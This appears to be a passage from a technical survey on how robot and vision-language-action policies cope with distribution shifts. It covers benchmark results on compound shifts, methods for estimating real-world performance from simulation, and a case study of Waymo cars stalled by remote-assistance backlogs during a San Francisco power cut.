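Fei and colleagues replayed recorded actions in scenes with new cameras, lighting, textures, image noise and extra objects, and kept more than 20,000 successful runs. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on these runs, which also included reworded instructions, raised its success rate with changed cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new data did not include changed starting poses, and the success rate with those rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Recorded actions can be replayed with a new camera because the correct actions stay the same, but a new starting pose requires different actions.

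The new training cameras differed from the test cameras by only about 5 degrees. *Homeward* also tested the fine-tuned model on other camera changes, with and without a method that corrects the image.

| Camera change | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, corrected image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus cameras | 62.5% | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| Moves around the scene, up to 60 degrees | 33.7% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
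| Drift during the episode | 56.0% | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| Different lens | 80.2% | 83.0% | 86.0% |

Fine-tuning also helped with camera changes outside its training range, although the model succeeded less often on those than on changes within the range. The correction method compares the current image with one reference image from the original camera, estimates how the camera has moved and redraws the scene from the original viewpoint. It draws the arm separately, using the measured joint angles. On one group of tasks, the correction raised the original model's success rate from 79.7% to 91.4%, but lowered it to 72.8% when the arm was not drawn separately. Like a better motor model, the correction reduces the shift instead of preparing the policy for it. It has worked only in simulation so far.

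Varied images are more useful if training also identifies which of them show the same state. Huang and colleagues started with a version of π0.5 that had no wrist camera and succeeded in 16.8% of tests with changed cameras. Training on pairs of images that showed one state from two viewpoints raised this to 79.8%. Adding a penalty whenever the two images led to different planned movements raised it to 87.2%. When the penalty instead compared images of unrelated states, success fell to 25.8%. On a real robot with a camera position not in the training data, their method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%.

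Broad pretraining may already cover much of the variation in appearance. *StarVLA-α* (2026) and *World Pilot* (2026) report good results with new lighting and backgrounds after robot training on standard LIBERO scenes alone. They credit pretraining on images and text or on video, though neither result isolates its effect. *StellaVLA* (2026), which gives the model a demonstration to follow, scored 23.5 points higher than a comparable model on changed viewpoints but only 0.1 points higher on changed layouts, where the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

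Results on real robots are mixed. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained only in simulation succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a robot it had never used, while the model it started from succeeded in none. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) combined video pretraining with broad randomization and reached 35% success over four tasks without real demonstrations. But more simulated data is not always enough. In *WCM* (2026), a policy that imitated 16,800 simulated samples never grasped an object on the real robot.

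## Several shifts at once

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, so they don't show how a policy will cope with a compound shift, in which several changes happen at once. For example, a cold morning can weaken a robot's battery and fog its camera.

### Twenty methods on one set of tests

Researchers usually test a robust method on the kind of shift it was designed for, in environments of their own choosing, which makes methods hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared collection of more than sixty simulated tasks in which observations, actions or the environment can change, either at random or as an adversary chooses. Both standard and robust methods often did poorly, even when the disturbance affected only one stage of the loop between agent and environment.

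Chen, Hu and colleagues published a larger comparison, *RobustRLlib*, in October 2026. Their library contains 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms, and their tests use 273 perturbation settings. In most of the tests, they train each method with five random seeds, freeze the policy and run it for 20 episodes in each setting. A random policy scores about 0 and a strong reference policy about 100.

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 settings, each of which changes one factor. For three simulated walking and hopping robots, the mildest of four levels of change multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe multiplies them by 0.6 or 1.4. Across all tasks, robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe, where both groups scored lower.

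Part of this lead comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Compared with their own base algorithms, families of robust methods that learn by interacting with a simulator gained 5.5 to 6.6 points on average. Families that learn from recorded data gained between −0.1 and 3.8. ATLA, which adds an adversary that falsifies observations, also trained for longer than the standard algorithm PPO: about 5 million steps, as in its original release, compared with 2 million.

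The decline at higher levels is partly due to the narrow uncertainty set used in training. On the three walking and hopping robots, domain randomization varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength only between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest test level is therefore at the edge of the training range, and the other three are outside it.

Chen and colleagues also found that the shift a method is meant to defend against does not reliably predict where it performs best. In 44 settings, mostly on the hopping robot, domain randomization, which targets changed dynamics, performed best under those and also under delays. A version of ATLA with memory, which targets false observations, performed best under those and also under disturbed actions. Among methods that learn from recorded data, the best method varied with the source of the shift. A designer therefore can't infer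 from a method's intended target how it will handle a compound shift, which may include sources the method wasn't designed for.

For the compound tests, Chen and colleagues used the strongest method of each kind, ATLA with memory and RORL, which learns from recorded data. The hopping robot faced changes in friction, mass and motor strength together with pushes, noisy torque and delayed commands. Delay alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, and the changes in dynamics lowered it by even more. The delay was only 8 to 16 milliseconds, about what engineers have measured on real legged robots. In a second task, in which an arm pushes an object, moving the goal lowered the score by a quarter. The combined changes lowered scores more than any single change did and left both methods with less than half their normal score.

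The benchmark also includes the VLA π0.5, trained to insert a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 0.33 under the largest blur. That blur altered the image by just 13%, while a brightness change about seven times as large barely lowered performance. This is further evidence against measuring visual shifts by pixel distance. But the score measures how closely the arm followed a recorded demonstration. It would not necessarily fall if the battery slipped out of the gripper, so the test may understate the harm from changed physics.

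A single performance score can also miss safety violations. In a simulated drawer-opening task with shifts outside the training ranges, domain randomization matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that also penalizes uncertain safety costs. SPiDR kept joint strain within its limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

### Whether losses multiply

Suppose a policy's success rate is s₀ in the normal environment, sᵢ or sⱼ under one of two shifts, and sᵢⱼ under both. If each shift removes a fixed share of successes whatever else has changed, then

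sᵢⱼ = sᵢ sⱼ / s₀.

A designer can calculate the right-hand side from single-shift tests and compare it with a test of the combined shifts. This comparison suits success rates, because a rate of zero has a clear meaning. It is less reliable for returns, because adding a constant to every reward changes the ratios.

The data for this check come from Fei and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds in 97.1% of normal trials. They ran 2,000 simulated trials for each of six changes and for each of the 15 possible pairs. The table shows six of the pairs.

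| Pair of changes | Success with each alone | Prediction if losses multiply | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8% and 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and image noise | 85.8% and 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Lighting and camera | 82.1% and 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Starting pose and image noise | 39.1% and 71.5% | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3% and 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
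| Object layout and lighting | 71.8% and 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

All 15 pairs did worse than the prediction, with between 6% and 25% fewer successes. Fei and colleagues express the shortfall as a covariance, which simplifies to

Δᵢⱼ = (s₀ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ sⱼ) / (s₀ + sᵢ + sⱼ + sᵢⱼ)²,

so it is negative exactly when the combination falls short of the product rule. Their significance test found 12 of the 15 gaps too large to be due to chance. It uses only the numbers of successes, and a calculation that also uses the failures makes all 15 significant at the 5% level.

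A new background lowers the success rate by 11 points on its own, and by another 20 points once the camera has moved. Some of these failures must come from the combination itself. 14.3% of trials failed with a new background alone, and 42.7% failed with a moved camera alone. If every trial that failed with both changes would also have failed with one of them alone, at most 57% could have failed with both. The actual figure was 62.3%, so at least 5% of trials failed that would have succeeded with either change alone.

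This can happen when each shift uses up part of the same margin for error. Suppose a gripper can miss the centre of a cup by 2 cm and still pick it up. A moved camera shifts its aim by 1.2 cm, and a new background shifts it by another 1.2 cm in the same direction. The robot always succeeds with either change alone but always fails with both, although the product rule predicts no loss. If the two errors pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel, making the combination easier than either change alone. Fei and colleagues suggest that the changes interfere with each other in the network's internal features, but they did not test this.

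Differences between tasks push combined success above the product rule's prediction. If an agent succeeded on half of the tasks under every change and failed on the other half under any change, its success rate would be 50% under each change alone and 50% under both together, but the product rule would predict 25%. The measured success rates under combined changes were below the product rule's prediction despite any such effect.

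The evidence comes from one model in one simulator. The faulty instructions described in the previous section may have affected the results, but correcting them helped this model only slightly, so they probably do not explain the largest gaps.

The results from *RobustRLlib* do not show whether losses multiply. On the hopping robot, delay alone left about a third of the score and changed dynamics alone left less. If losses multiply, the two together would leave at most about a ninth. A combined score below half is consistent with that, but also with much milder or harsher interactions.

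Progress on single shifts is easier to find. Each task in the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark involves only one category of change. In October 2026, *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* reported that its method raised success with changed cameras from 80.2% to 88.4%, but success with changed starting poses rose only 0.3 points, to about 37%. Even if combining the two changes did no more harm than multiplying these success rates implies, the model would succeed only about a third of the time.

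### A range for each source

A designer can build a set for compound shifts by giving each source of shift a range and allowing every combination:

Ω = Ω_dynamics × Ω_sensing × Ω_timing × Ω_scene.

This set is a product over kinds of shift, not over states as a rectangular set is, so a delay or a friction value can still stay the same for a whole episode.

Each source needs its own range because the sources have no common unit. A rule such as "everything may change by 20%" works for gravity but not for delay, which is zero in many simulators and stays zero when scaled. The same percentage can also be harmless for one source and disastrous for another, as with brightness and blur. Ranges don't carry over between robots either. In the compound tests of *RobustRLlib*, the masses of the hopping robot's links varied from 0.81 to 1.17 times normal, and those of the pushing arm from 0.03 to 32 times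 normal.

Each range also has to include the values its source reaches when one cause affects several sources. If a designer takes the range of battery voltages from warm days and the range of image contrast from clear days, the product of the two ranges does not include the conditions of a cold morning. Wide enough ranges do include them, but the product then also contains combinations that cannot occur, such as an icy floor on a hot afternoon. The designer can remove those combinations by making the floor condition and the battery voltage depend on a shared temperature.

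Testing one source of shift at a time covers very few of the possible combinations. With six sources and five settings for each, there are 30 tests of one source, 375 tests of two and 15,625 tests of all six. Domain randomization avoids testing every combination by drawing them at random, but it rarely draws an extreme one. If it draws the six sources independently and uniformly, all of them fall in the worst fifth of their ranges once in 15,625 episodes on average. In deployment, cold weather could put several of them there every morning. To cover such cases, the designer can draw the shared cause first and then the settings it produces, or use an adversary to search for bad combinations.

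### From simulated scores to real ones

A simulation benchmark contains only the shifts programmed into it, and it cannot show how often each occurs in deployment. Simulation may also give misleading results about policies without any deliberate shift. *WorldEval* (2025) reports that simulation was an inadequate test of real robot policies, even with identical tasks and objects and considerable work to match the images. That paper was promoting an alternative, in which a video model predicts the outcome.

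NVIDIA researchers have proposed measuring the mismatch. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, would run policies in realistic simulated scenes with changed objects, textures, lighting and cameras, and then in matching real scenes. They would compare success rates, the paths the robot takes and the ranking of results, which matters because a simulator that overrates every policy may still identify the best one. They would also use Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that the real success rate S exceeds a threshold θ:

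P(S > θ | simulated result) ∝ P(simulated result | S > θ) × P(S > θ).

For example, suppose 30% of earlier policies exceeded 80% success on the real robot. Of those, 90% had passed a simulated test, as had 40% of the others. A new policy that passes the test then has a probability of 0.27/(0.27 + 0.28), or 49%, of exceeding 80% on the real robot. The calculation requires both simulated and real results for earlier policies, and to apply to compound shifts, those results would have to include them. Yang and colleagues left these measurements to future experiments.

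Another approach uses simulators to decide how much each real trial should count. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, which appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, want to estimate a robot's average real score from few trials. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A bank of simulators predicts the average score m and the variance v of individual scores.
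2. The method bets that the next real result will be on the same side of the current estimate τ as m is. Its stake is λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1, where λ is at most 1.
3. The robot performs a real trial, and the simulators that predicted the result well gain influence in the bank.
4. The new estimate is the average of all real results so far, weighted by their stakes.

With λ = 0.5, v = 0.2 and m = 0.6, the stake is 0.5 when the current estimate is 0.40 and 0.05 when it is 0.58. The estimate therefore moves quickly when it is far from the simulators' combined prediction and slowly when it is close. This helps if the prediction is good, but it can hold the estimate near a wrong value. Mahboob and colleagues prove that the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the plain average exactly when the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce.

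The method also tracks imaginary winnings, starting from 1. If the bets have no advantage, the winnings have at most a 5% chance of finishing at 20 or more. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the simulators predict something about the real robot, but Mahboob and colleagues caution that the winnings do not give the probability that the estimate is better than a plain average.

In a test on a real arm that moved a bucket about 10 cm, the method had to estimate the average placement error from 30 consecutive trials at a time, with the average over all 119 trials taken as the true value. Most banks did better than the plain average, especially in later trials, but a deliberately skewed bank did not help. The evidence is thin because the 90 runs of 30 trials overlapped heavily, and 119 trials contain only three full runs that don't overlap. The banks were also simple probability distributions,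 not robot simulators. In a separate test on a simulated humanoid, a bank of ten simulators with randomized physics did worse than the simple distributions at first but better in later trials.

Betting also assumes that all the real trials are independent and are run under the same conditions. To make this assumption plausible, the researchers restarted the arm and let it cool for at least a minute before each trial. The estimate applies only to the conditions of those trials.

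### A power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may go. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

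The trouble grew with the number of requests. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout but had problems as it continued into the evening. Emergency services could not get through either. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's line for first responders. San Francisco listed three events in a filing to the state regulator in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response.

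A shared service can fail this way when requests exceed its capacity. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and the staff can answer 2,000 requests an hour. If a blackout makes each car ask three times an hour, 1,000 requests are waiting after the first hour, and a car that asks at that point waits half an hour. The stopped cars also hold up traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the cars were blocking others, and that this is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car as independent.

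A test of one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the long wait, because the answer would arrive promptly. In a model of a single car, the waiting time is part of the environment and depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. A rectangular set can include the blackout only if the marginal at a dark light allows a very long wait. A limit on the number of deviating states would exclude the blackout unless it was large enough to cover every dark light on a car's route.

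Waymo responded by removing the cars' shared dependence on remote assistance during power cuts. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This change only addresses power cuts, and other unusual events can still strand many cars together. On July 4, 2026, according to KQED, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.
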